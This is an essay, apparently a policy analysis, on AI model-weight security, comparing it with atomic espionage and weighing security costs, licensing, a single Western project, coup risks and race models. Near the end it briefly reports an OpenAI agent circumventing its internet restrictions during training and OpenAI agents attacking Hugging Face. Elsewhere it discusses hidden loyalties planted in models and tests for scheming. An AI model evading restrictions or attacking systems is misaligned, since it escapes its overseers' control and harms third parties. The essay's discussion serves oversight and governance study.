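The officials overestimated what the Soviets had gained. Fuchs had accurately passed on the American concept of 1946, which American scientists later found did not work. Moscow gave his report to one group of physicists and kept it from another. The report misled the first group, whose successors were still pursuing the idea at the end of 1953. The second group, which included Andrei Sakharov, developed a different design, which the Soviet Union tested successfully in August 1953.

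Truman's announcement may have done more for the Soviet hydrogen bomb than Fuchs did. Soviet physicists had recommended going ahead in the summer of 1949, but Beria was preoccupied with the atomic test and did nothing. When he learned of Truman's decision, he immediately asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them before the end of February 1950. Each government sped up because of what it learned about the other. The United States had given its own hydrogen bomb low priority until the Soviet atomic test, which espionage may have brought forward by about two years.

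### How secrecy helped create a third nuclear power

Britain had decided in 1941 to build a bomb, before the United States did. It then merged its work into the Manhattan Project and sent around twenty scientists to Los Alamos, on the understanding that the two countries would continue to share information after the war. In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which prohibited sharing information about nuclear weapons with any other country, including Britain. Nunn May's exposure had helped the supporters of strict secrecy.

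In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, had reportedly argued that he did not want his successors to be lectured as his American counterpart had just lectured him. Britain tested its bomb off the coast of Australia in October 1952. The United States resumed full cooperation with Britain in 1958, after Britain had tested hydrogen bombs.

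The McMahon Act was only one cause of Britain's decision to build its own bomb. British military chiefs had recommended a national bomb in October 1945, before Congress passed the law, and Britain would probably have wanted some weapons of its own even if the Americans had kept sharing. But the law ended a joint programme and gave Britain a strong reason to start a separate one, while doing nothing to stop the Soviet Union, which already had the design.

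Britain's progress also helps show how much a known design helped. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and remembered much of their work there, but Britain took nearly six years to go from deciding to build a bomb to testing one. The Soviet Union, with stolen plans and a devastated economy, tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima. Britain spent much less, gave the bomb a lower priority and did not have enough plutonium until 1952. In both countries, scientists knew roughly how to build a bomb long before they were able to build one.

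### What carries over to AI

According to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, experts and officials often compare the possible arrival of superintelligence to the early atomic age, including the American monopoly. Toby Ord recommends the history to people who develop transformative technologies because it is so well studied (*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, 2022). *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* covers theft in the most detail.

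That essay compares uranium with computer chips and the equipment for making them. The attempt to corner the uranium supply might have worked much better if spies had not helped the Soviets with the plutonium bomb, so the essay suggests that controls on chips and on information could likewise reinforce each other. Chips are probably easier to control than uranium, because a country can find ore in its own ground but has to learn to manufacture advanced chips. However, chips can be rented abroad, which has no parallel in the history of uranium.

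The comparison with atomic espionage fits model weights less well. Bomb plans are useless without plutonium, and the Soviet Union needed reactors, mines and hundreds of thousands of workers to use them. Model weights are the finished product, and a thief needs only enough chips to run them. A stolen model would therefore probably save a follower a larger share of the total effort than Fuchs saved the Soviet Union, although it would go out of date much faster than a bomb design. Algorithmic secrets are more like bomb plans, since a thief still has to train a model.

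The value of stolen AI secrets depends on what drives progress in AI. If progress comes mainly from making models larger with known techniques, then according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, no single secret would probably be as useful as the implosion design. A thief might gain more from details of data and engineering, and from researchers' judgement about which directions are promising, but that judgement is hard to write down. A state could instead bring over the people who have it, but the Soviet Union made little use of the spies who fled there, such as Seborer, because it did not fully trust them.

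People who spy on AI labs would probably have different motives too. The most important atomic spies acted out of sympathy for Communism, which had followers all over the world, including some scientists at the heart of the project. According to the essay, money and nationalism are likely to matter more in AI, and AI espionage would increase the risk of catastrophe, partly by making rivals more hostile. A commenter disagreed that it would make them more hostile, arguing that governments expect to be spied on and mostly pretend to be outraged. The reaction to Nunn May and Fuchs suggests that an unexpected spy in a sensitive place can still change policy.

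Participants in a workshop noted, in a report by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), that governments developed the bomb and controlled it tightly from the beginning, while private companies lead AI development for commercial reasons. Congress could cut Britain off from atomic information with a single law because the state owned almost everything important to the program. AI companies sell access to their models around the world, publish some of their weights and hire from one another. A government that wanted to protect AI as the United States protected the bomb would have to stop much of this. In his history of nuclear secrecy, *Restricted Data* (2021), Wellerstein warns that such controls are hard to remove once they exist.

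## Who gains when security is expensive or mandatory

The American government paid for the secrecy around the atomic bomb, so no company had to weigh that cost against sales. AI companies pay for most of their own security, which small ones find harder to afford. The cost of security could therefore reduce the number of frontier developers, whether or not the security prevents theft.

### Why small companies pay more

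Much of the cost of protecting a model does not depend on how many customers it has. The weights need the same guards, isolated networks and staff checks whether a million or a hundred million people use the model.

Public estimates of that cost are rare. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposed that the American government build AI data centres able to resist the strongest states, and thought they would cost tens of billions of dollars. A $20 billion facility that lasts ten years costs $2 billion a year before interest. That figure includes some chips and buildings that a company would need anyway, but leaves out guards, vetting and lost working time. So $2 billion a year is a rough guess for the highest levels of security, and lower levels would cost far less.

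Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion. The table shows the share of revenue that companies of different sizes would spend on security. The last column assumes that only half of Anthropic's $2 billion is a fixed cost and that the rest grows in proportion to revenue.

| Yearly revenue | Whole cost fixed | Half the cost fixed |
|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | 3% | 3% |
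| $20 billion | 10% | 7% |
| $5 billion | 40% | 22% |
| $1 billion | 200% | 102% |

A company with $1 billion in revenue would have to spend $1 billion or $2 billion on security. Amazon and Meta could easily pay for this out of their other businesses, so the cost mainly affects independent start-ups. Investors might cover the cost for a few years if they expected the start-up to grow, as they already do with chips.

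A fixed cost such as security can reduce the number of developers the market supports. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar point out that a second project can cover its costs if total revenue is more than double the cost of one. Suppose frontier AI earns $66 billion a year in total, and staying at the frontier costs each company $12 billion. Five companies can then cover their costs. If each also has to spend $2 billion on security, only four can.

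Security costs affect the number of frontier companies less as other costs grow. If total revenue were $165 billion and staying at the frontier cost $30 billion, the market would have room for five companies with or without the security bill. Spending on compute has been growing fast, so security is likely to be a smaller barrier than chips.

### Required security as a licence

Nevo argues that a company that spends heavily on security puts itself at a disadvantage if its competitors don't. A law requiring the same level of security from everyone would solve this problem. But it would also in effect be a licensing requirement, because a company that could not reach that level would have to stop operating, however careful it was in other ways.

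Money would not always be enough to get the licence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that some protections against the strongest states would take years to prepare and might require government help. If a law demanded them soon, an established company that had started early could comply, while a newcomer with a better model would have to wait. The incumbents' engineers would probably also help write the standard. It would then be reasonable to suspect, as the Federal Trade Commission's chair does, that AI companies want regulation as a barrier to newcomers, even if they also had good safety reasons.

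Existing laws are much weaker than a licensing requirement. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models and to do what they publish, but it does not set a level of security. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and follows the California law in many respects. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, but leaves regulators to decide what is adequate.

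Training could also require an official licence. Davidson and Hadshar mention that a central body could approve the training of any significantly more capable AI. The purpose is to stop companies from neglecting safety, but the body would also decide who could compete.

### Keeping the best models for chosen customers

Security can also give a developer a reason to sell its best model to only a few customers. Anthropic restricted access to the whole Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. In September, OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra widely but made the public version refuse advanced hacking requests and reserved the full abilities for a small group.

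Both restrictions had a plausible safety purpose, since defenders could repair weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. But they also let security firms with access find flaws that their competitors could not, and the developer chose which firms got access. Restricting a model also helps its developer, because the model is harder for rivals to distil and needs fewer chips to serve.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer restricts a model for safety or for profit, because either motive can lead to the same decision. One sign would be whether the developer lifts the restriction once others can get the same abilities elsewhere. The safety case for keeping Mythos Preview from customers became much weaker once anyone could download GLM-5.3, which has similar hacking abilities.

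*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) explains why restrictions on who can get an AI ability become harder to maintain. After one developer demonstrates an ability, the cost of reproducing it falls, so more people find it worth acquiring. If an ability costs $1 billion to reproduce and the cost falls sixfold a year, which is Epoch AI's central estimate for compute, it will cost about $170 million after one year and $28 million after two. Many more organisations can afford $28 million than $1 billion. A developer's control over who gets a particular ability is therefore temporary, and it can keep such control only by producing new abilities that others lack.

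Competition also makes it costly to hold back a model. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's note imagined five developers with equally good models. Starting to sell would cost each one $10 million. A single seller could earn $100 million, but if several sold, competition would push their profit towards zero, so all five might prefer to sell nothing. A co-author of the note doubted this, since any developer could start selling at any time and all of them need revenue eventually. The commenter conceded that this outcome was unlikely.

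The author was more worried about a single developer with a large lead. Such a developer could sell older models at a high price and keep the newest for itself, which would help it stay ahead. Strong security would make that strategy safer.

### What strong security costs the leader

Some security measures slow incumbents' own research, so incumbents do not gain from all of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two highest levels of protection for algorithmic secrets to "reshape how organizations operate". For example, researchers might work in isolated rooms shielded against electronic eavesdropping.

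They think protecting secrets conflicts more with productivity than protecting weights does. A company can lock its weights on a few machines and let most staff work normally, but protecting its methods means restricting much more of their daily work. The lower security levels are cheap and mostly match what good companies already do. A company could also protect its weights strongly and its methods only lightly if it thought thieves were more interested in the weights.

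A small loss of speed can eventually cost more than a theft. Suppose a leader and its follower improve at the same rate, and new security rules then make the leader slower by a fraction *s*. A lead of *L* months will last

*L* / *s* months.

If the leader is three months ahead and loses 10% of its speed, the follower catches up after 30 months. If the leader loses 20%, the follower catches up after 15 months, and if it loses half, after six. At a 20% loss of speed, the three to five months that perfect weight security might add to a lead would be gone in 15 to 25 months.

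Nobody outside the companies knows what *s* would be. Anthropic built its isolated prototypes partly to measure it, and the result would be one of the most useful numbers the company could publish. AI may reduce *s*, because automated researchers do not need to travel or attend conferences, though they would still need access to code and data.

A security rule that applied to every American developer would not change their ranking much, but Chinese developers would gain on all of them. Strong security may therefore give large American companies an advantage over small ones while making it easier for foreign companies to catch up. It would also slow the leaders' progress, which is what many supporters of pacing want.

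### A single Western project

If government decided that only one organisation could meet the security it required, the number of Western frontier developers would fall to one. Davidson and Hadshar analysed this case in late 2024. They considered a single project formed by merging all the existing projects or by closing all but the leader. They counted Google DeepMind as American because most of its data centres are in the United States, and did not expect other Western countries to have serious competitors.

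A single project would reduce racing between Western companies because it would have no Western rivals, though teams inside it might still compete. Davidson and Hadshar do not expect a very large gain, because regulation could also restrain racing among several companies. Competition sometimes improves safety too, because companies check each other's systems for faults and publish safety research partly to look more responsible than their rivals.

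The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. Combining American chips in one project could lengthen the American lead and give the project more time to pause before superintelligence. But China might combine its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. A large project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive. And if the government had created the project to beat China, the project's leaders might find a pause politically difficult even with a long lead.

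Some commenters thought the bureaucracy was an advantage because it would delay dangerous AI. One compared the project to nuclear fusion research, which in his view slowed after governments concentrated their money on one type of reactor. Another replied that fusion was probably centralised because it was hard, and that better magnets and electronics explain its recent revival. The example is weak evidence, since AI companies already know a method that works. One project is probably easier to stop than several, but that helps only if somebody in charge wants to stop it.

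The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government. But it would be a more attractive target, and China might start trying to steal from it earlier, before its defences were ready. It could also employ more people. In one example, the government replaces three labs of 100 staff each with a project of 1,000.

A commenter objected that the comparison between one project and several should hold the AI's capability constant. A thief gains as much from a given model whether one project or several could have built it, so better protection should simply make theft less likely. The paper's reply was that creating a single project would itself signal to China that the United States considered AGI decisive and meant to dominate. That seems right, but China already treats AI as strategically important, so the signal might not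 change much.

### Are several projects only as safe as the weakest?

Other commenters thought the note was too favourable towards having several projects. If three companies have similar models, a thief needs to break into only one and will choose the one with the poorest defences.

One commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of success against a single project. With three projects, the thief has to divide its effort and has less interest in each, so its chance against each falls to 33%. Its chance of succeeding at least once is still

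1 − 0.67³ ≈ 70%.

To make three projects as safe as one, the chance against each would have to fall to about 21%.

The result depends on the assumption that the three attempts are independent. If the same government team protected all three projects in the same way, an attack or defence that worked at one would probably work at the others. If the three attempts always succeeded or failed together, the thief's overall chance would be 33%, lower than against the single project. The companies also would not be equal in practice, so a thief who broke into the weakest might get a model that was months behind the best one.

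One author replied that the right test was whether several projects would be secure enough, even if a single project would be more secure. The author expected that the government could provide two to five projects with SL4, and perhaps SL5. If that estimate is right, the government could cover most of today's frontier developers, but neither author claimed to be a security expert. OpenAI and Anthropic were still at about level three in the reviews reported in December 2026.

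Davidson and Hadshar concluded that a single project would probably be harmful, mainly because it would concentrate power, though they described this as very uncertain. They accepted that they would be wrong if only one project could be secured well enough, or if regulators could not restrain several projects. They also put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who put that chance much higher could reasonably worry more about humans losing control of AI and less about which people control it.

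In a later comment, one author had become more worried about racing. They still thought two projects were probably better than one, but now also thought two were probably better than six. On that view, moderately reducing the current number of developers, which is between four and six, would help, but cutting it to one would do harm.

### Coups and protection against insiders

Davidson and Hadshar worry about a single project mainly because it could help a small group seize power. The project would be close to the government and have no Western rival with similar AI, and there would be fewer outside experts to notice misconduct.

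In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a longer Forethought report from 2025, Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden described three dangers:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse illegal orders, with AI systems that obey only them.
- Someone could give an AI hidden loyalties, so that it serves a person or group while appearing to serve everyone.
- A few people could keep powerful AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

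Security can make the third danger worse, because its purpose is to stop others from getting the model. If nobody can steal or copy the best AI, the people who control it may have an advantage that no court, parliament or rival company can match. Theft by a foreign government would be a poor remedy, because it would give another powerful organisation the same tools without making either of them answerable to the public.

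Good security can also protect a model from its own developers. Someone who wants to give an AI a hidden loyalty has to change its training data, instructions or weights. Nevo recommends that companies stop insiders from copying weights or from changing them on their own. Companies can keep records that no single employee can delete and require several people to approve a change.

Suppose a conspirator needs three reviewers to approve a suspicious change, and each has a 1 in 50 chance of approving it. If the reviewers decide independently, the change gets through once in 125,000 attempts on average. If the conspirator is the chief executive and picks three loyal reviewers, it may get through every time.

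A company's leaders can dismiss the security staff or change the rules, so protection against insiders works better against a rogue engineer than against them. Outside auditors or government inspectors with their own access to the records could make it harder for leaders to get around security. But a coup led from within the government might involve the people who appoint the inspectors.

Compartmentalisation also leaves fewer employees who could see that something was wrong. If several companies develop frontier models, experts at one might detect a hidden loyalty in another's model. However, Davidson and Hadshar note that fierce competition could also help a conspirator, since a chief executive could use the race as an excuse to skip the usual checks. The security measures that best reduce the risk of a coup limit changes to a model and leave its behaviour open to outside testing.

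### Public money, exemptions and shared facilities

Governments could reduce the advantage of large companies by paying for some of the security. Nevo argues for public funding because a company suffers only part of the harm when its systems fail. For example, if a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in a war, the developer's profits might not change until the war began.

Nevo wants American agencies to develop tools for checking software, protecting hardware and vetting staff, and wants the intelligence services to attack important AI systems every three months to find weaknesses. The government would not have to make companies use the tools immediately, so strong security would be available in an emergency without shutting small firms out now.

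Shared research helps small companies most, because a method for finding flaws in code costs about the same to develop whether one company uses it or ten. But guards, secure buildings and staff checks cost money every year. If public research halved the assumed $2 billion cost of security, the company with $1 billion in revenue would still spend all its revenue on security. Research funding alone would therefore not make the highest levels of security affordable to start-ups.

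Common standards could also save companies work, since a newcomer could follow a shared plan instead of inventing its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI labs, data centre operators and national security officials, who are drafting a technical plan and a standard for SL5. But large companies may write a standard that suits their own buildings and software.

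A second remedy is to exempt small firms. The strictest duties in California's law apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is sensible for a law that mostly requires documents, but it would not protect the $1 billion company from an expensive requirement. To keep a fixed cost of $2 billion below 10% of revenue, lawmakers would have to exempt every company that earns less than $20 billion a year.

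An exemption that generous would leave gaps, because a small company can sometimes have a very capable model, and thieves would look for the strongest model among the exempt companies. Setting the threshold by what a model can do would be safer. Most small companies would still be exempt because their models are well behind the frontier, and a thief would gain little by stealing them when similar ones are free to download. The few small companies at the frontier would still face the full cost, so they would need some other help.

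Developers could share secure facilities. Nevo proposes data centres that the government owns and runs with private partners, like the American national laboratories. The first ones would be small and would only run models, not train them, partly so that a company could move a model there if it found after training that the model was dangerous. If a facility cost $2 billion a year and companies paid in proportion to their use, a start-up that used 1% of it would pay $20 million a year. That would be 2% of its revenue if it earned $1 billion.

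But a shared facility would hold several companies' models, so one successful attack could expose them all. The government would also have to decide who got space when it ran short. A start-up that depended on that decision would still, in effect, need a licence, unless the rules for allocating space were public and it could appeal.

A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's note suggested combining a single secure developer with competition. One project would train the base models and test them for catastrophic risks, and more than five private companies would then adapt and sell them. The project could not sell anything or engage in politics. This would limit the race within the West to train larger models and still give customers a choice. But the limits on the project would have to withstand pressure from the people running it, and Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such a powerful project would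 follow its own rules.

They also consider requiring a leading developer to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. If effective compute grows about twentyfold a year (3.3 times from more computing power and six times from better methods), those models would be roughly nine months behind. Open-weight models are only about six months behind, so the rule would add little today. It would become useful if developers stopped publishing weights or one of them gained a much longer lead, but every buyer would then need security good enough to protect the weights.

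## What security hides from rivals and the public

Strong security also limits what outsiders can learn about a developer's models. A rival that cannot steal a model may not know how good it is, and regulators and the public may not find out how the developer uses it.

### Fear of a model nobody can see

In the online discussion about stolen weights, one participant argued that uncertainty alone can speed up a race, apart from any effect of security on the reward for winning. Suppose two developers are equally advanced, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If losing would be terrible, each speeds up in case it is behind. Each then notices the other's extra spending, becomes more worried and speeds up further. This can happen even if neither estimate is biased. He compared this to nuclear weapons, where two countries find it easier to stop building warheads if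 they can count each other's. He guessed that the world would be safest if the major powers could get at each other's models.

Openness prevents a race only when the developers are already afraid enough to start one. Suppose speeding up lowers a developer's payoff by 15 but prevents a loss of 60 if the rival is ahead. The developer speeds up if it thinks the chance of that is above 25%. If two equal developers each put the chance at 30%, both speed up, and seeing each other's models would calm them. If they put it at 20%, neither speeds up, and seeing the models could only make things worse, by revealing that the rival is ahead after all. Another participant expected companies to underestimate how close their rivals were to superintelligence, in which case openness would alarm them.

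The American missile programme of the late 1950s is a partial precedent. According to *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, with hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". In 1961 the Americans discovered that the Soviets had 4 missiles, when they themselves had 40. Better information did not end the buildup, and the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965.

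AI is also harder to measure than missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI can't be counted the way planes can, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could examine the same model and still disagree about who was ahead.

### Proving how strong a model is

Theft is a poor way to reassure a rival, because the thief also gets a model that can help with its own research. Another participant therefore suggested that developers keep their weights secure but let rivals use their models through the ordinary service, so that everyone could see what everyone else had.

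Testing a model would give rivals little material for distillation if the developer limited use of the model. A test with 1,000 problems, at 25,000 tokens each, produces 25 million tokens, under 1% of the roughly 4 billion that Epoch AI considers enough to distil DeepSeek's R1.

A rival using a developer's service can't tell whether it runs the developer's best model or whether the developer has weakened the answers. A test can prove that a developer has at least a certain ability, but a frightened rival wants to know that the developer has nothing better. To show that, the developer would have to account for its chips, since training a frontier model occupies a large cluster for months. Inspectors who knew what every large cluster was doing could rule out most hidden training runs, though they might miss a new method that needed much less computing power.

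The participants disagreed about whether anyone could build such a system without giving away secrets. One thought that it was possible with considerable effort, and that spies might provide enough information anyway. Spies could plausibly do so even if a lab's weights were very secure, because many employees know roughly how good a model is without being able to copy it. A lab that compartmentalised its research to protect its methods would hide more from spies than one that only secured its weights.

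### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Openness does not calm a race in every formal model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. In one example, two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities of 1.6 and 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 2. If both numbers are public, the leader sees that its margin is small, chooses a safety level of 0.2 and causes a disaster 80% of the time. If each team knows only its own number, both think they are probably ahead and choose complete safety.

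The result is the opposite for teams with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. If capabilities are public, the leader sees that its lead is large enough for complete safety. If they are private, it knows only that it is fairly weak, so it cuts corners on safety and causes a disaster 40% of the time.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these disaster probabilities for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum capability (*μ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
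|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Teams are always safest, or tied for safest, when they know nothing about any team's capabilities, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this situation because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers constantly test their own models, so security can only move them between the last two columns. Openness is more dangerous than secrecy in two of the four rows and safer in one.

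Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. The higher the number *m*, which they call decisiveness, the less luck matters. If one side's score is higher by *d*, its odds of winning are *e*^(*md*) to 1. With a lead of 0.1, its chance of winning is 65% when *m* is 6 and 99% when *m* is 50.

In the plotted example, openness raises the risk when *m* is above about 6 and lowers it below that. Two rivals who know they are level are tempted to cut safety because a slightly higher score may decide the race. As *m* falls, luck matters more and a small cut helps less, so they become more careful. Rivals who can't see each other respond less to this change, because each still has to worry that the other is reckless.

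Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 started a race because it showed the Americans that they were close behind. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret from 1979 and provoked no race with its neighbours. But its neighbours may not have been able to build such weapons anyway, so secrecy may have done little to prevent a race.

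The top position among AI companies changed hands twice in the autumn of 2026, so a small lead has not been decisive so far, which favours openness. But the first company whose AI can automate research might keep its lead permanently. Rivals who believed this and knew they were close to each other would have a strong reason to cut corners.

### Catching a rival that speeds up

In both of these models, each side chooses its level of safety once. Real companies can watch each other and respond, which gives openness another use. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which Clark summarised in his newsletter, models two firms that risk a shared disaster and can each stop for good. Both eventually stop if they can monitor each other precisely enough.

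If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the first to stop may lose so much before the other follows that neither stops, and a disaster eventually becomes certain. Each firm may also suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If the suspicion is strong, both firms race until disaster. If it is moderate, they might stop at once or never.

A little more openness can make moderate suspicion worse. When a firm learns quickly that its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting to see, so both firms wait. Stopping first becomes safe only when detection is faster still. A hotline or an occasional inspection might therefore do less good than continuous monitoring, and could even do harm.

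*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) studies firms that can slow down and speed up again. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that research. Two firms can hold their technology to the pace of safety research if each threatens to race as soon as the other does. But each firm sees the other's progress only when the other deploys a new model. If six months pass before a firm deploys one, and safety research moves at half of full speed, a firm that cheats gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival notices.

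Their formula gives the longest delay at which such restraint can survive. Suppose that:

- safety research moves at half of full speed,
- a year of full-speed work multiplies a firm's own profit by 2.7 and cuts its rival's by 55%,
- firms discount future profits by 30% a year.

| Yearly risk once a firm outruns safety research | Longest delay before rivals see a new model |
|---|---|
| 10% | No delay |
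| 12% | 3 months |
| 15% | 7 months |
| 20% | 14 months |
| 50% or more | Any delay |

These inputs are invented, so only the pattern matters. If the danger is small, even full openness can't stop a race. If it is very large, firms hold back no matter how much they can hide. Secrecy matters when the danger is between these extremes, where a few months can decide whether restraint lasts.

The models disagree because they consider different kinds of openness. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, firms learn how close the race is, which can tempt them to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival is keeping to a slow pace, which makes it safer to do the same. An inspector could report that a company was within an agreed limit without revealing how good its AI models were. Rivals would then get the information that supports restraint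 but little of the information that tempts them to race.

### Unreleased models at work inside the companies

A model can do harm before it is deployed. The OpenAI agent that got around its internet restrictions in September 2026, for example, was still in training. Fudenberg and Koh's version with hidden progress leaves out this risk, because in it only deployed models can cause a disaster.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines how companies use models that only their own staff and systems can reach. The report, from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found little public information about this use. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

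Stix and colleagues expected companies to keep their best models to themselves for longer. A model that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more inside the company than on sale, and rivals learn less from a model they cannot use. Models kept inside the company may also have fewer restrictions, and some researchers work with versions that never refuse a request. A model that writes the company's code may be able to reach its computing clusters, its training methods and the tools staff use to monitor it. Companies also have less commercial reason to fix faults that customers never see. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that much of this was speculation because outsiders could not check it.

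Rules that protect weights and secrets make it harder to check a company's safety work. If only a few people can use a model, few can notice a skipped safety test. If researchers publish less, outsiders can't examine the methods behind a company's safety claims. A company can also cite security when it refuses to answer questions.

Suppose that each person who can see a problem has a 2% chance of reporting it outside the company, independently of the others. If 100 people have access, the chance that at least one reports it is 87%. If the company limits access to 20 people to stop spies, the chance falls to 33%. Legal protection that raised each person's chance of reporting from 2% to 10% would raise it to 88%. Strong whistleblower protection could therefore make up for much tighter access, though a small team of loyal colleagues would probably report problems less often than this calculation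 suggests.

Stix and colleagues recommend both tighter access and more disclosure. They would let staff use the strongest internal models only if their work required it, perhaps after a security check. Before starting to use such a model, a company would test it for signs of scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company would disclose the results and its safety measures to selected staff and government agencies. In return, the government could help with security and energy supply. This would keep secrets from thieves, but the public would have to trust the agencies, and a foreign rival would learn nothing.

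### Letting outsiders in without letting secrets out

By late 2026, AI companies had promised some outside scrutiny, and a few laws required more. How much could leak through each measure depends on who receives the information.

| Measure | What it reveals | What it could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside the company | Unreleased models' abilities, the pace of research, safety decisions | Methods and plans, if spies recruit an evaluator or one talks to a rival |
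| Incident reports | What went wrong, after it happened | Weaknesses that attackers could use, hints of new abilities |
| Whistleblower protection | Decisions that managers would rather hide | Trade secrets, if the employee goes to the press |
| Audits | Whether the company does the safety work it promised | The size and use of its computing clusters |

Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit, reveal the most. Fudenberg and Koh name METR as an evaluator that could shorten the delay before rivals learn of a company's progress. But if evaluators report only to the company they work in, and their findings don't reach its rivals, those rivals will remain as uncertain as before.

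Each evaluator is another person a spy could recruit. Ten evaluators increase the number of people with inside access by only 0.2% in a company of 5,000, but by 50% in a research team of 20. Companies can reduce the danger by letting evaluators test a model without being able to copy its weights. Methods are harder to protect, because an evaluator who judges the pace of research has to know something about how the research is done. An evaluator who moves between competing companies could also accidentally carry secrets from one to another.

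Incident reports reveal less because each covers a single event and the company can fix a weakness before describing it publicly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and lets them remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish. It also requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which partly addresses Stix and colleagues' complaint. But incident reporting depends on the company noticing an incident and admitting to it. Hugging Face could disclose the July attack by OpenAI's agents because it was the victim. If a model misbehaves only on its developer's own computers, outsiders are unlikely to find out.

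The California law also protects employees who report serious dangers, but its special protections cover only staff who assess or manage such risks. Other employees have to rely on more general laws. Reporting confidentially to a regulator with secure offices would expose fewer secrets than talking to a newspaper, but employees will do so only if they expect the regulator to act.

Audits are probably the easiest form of oversight to combine with strict secrecy. Gan notes that monitoring how much computing power a lab uses for safety does not reveal its research findings. An outside auditor of the kind the White House accord promises could confirm that a lab used 20% of its computing power for safety without describing any experiments. However, a company could label ordinary research as safety work, and an auditor who knew too little about the research might not notice.

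The participants in the online discussion disagreed about how much the public should know. One wanted the world to learn almost immediately when an AI could do most AI research, because public pressure would make it harder for a company or government to seize power in secret. Another feared that such news would increase international tension and attract thieves. He preferred to post government inspectors permanently in the labs and classify the details. Under his plan, China would know that the US government was watching something important but not what it was, and that uncertainty could lead China to speed up its own work. Inspectors accepted by both governments could reduce the fear, but each government would have to let them into labs it had just spent billions of dollars securing against the other.
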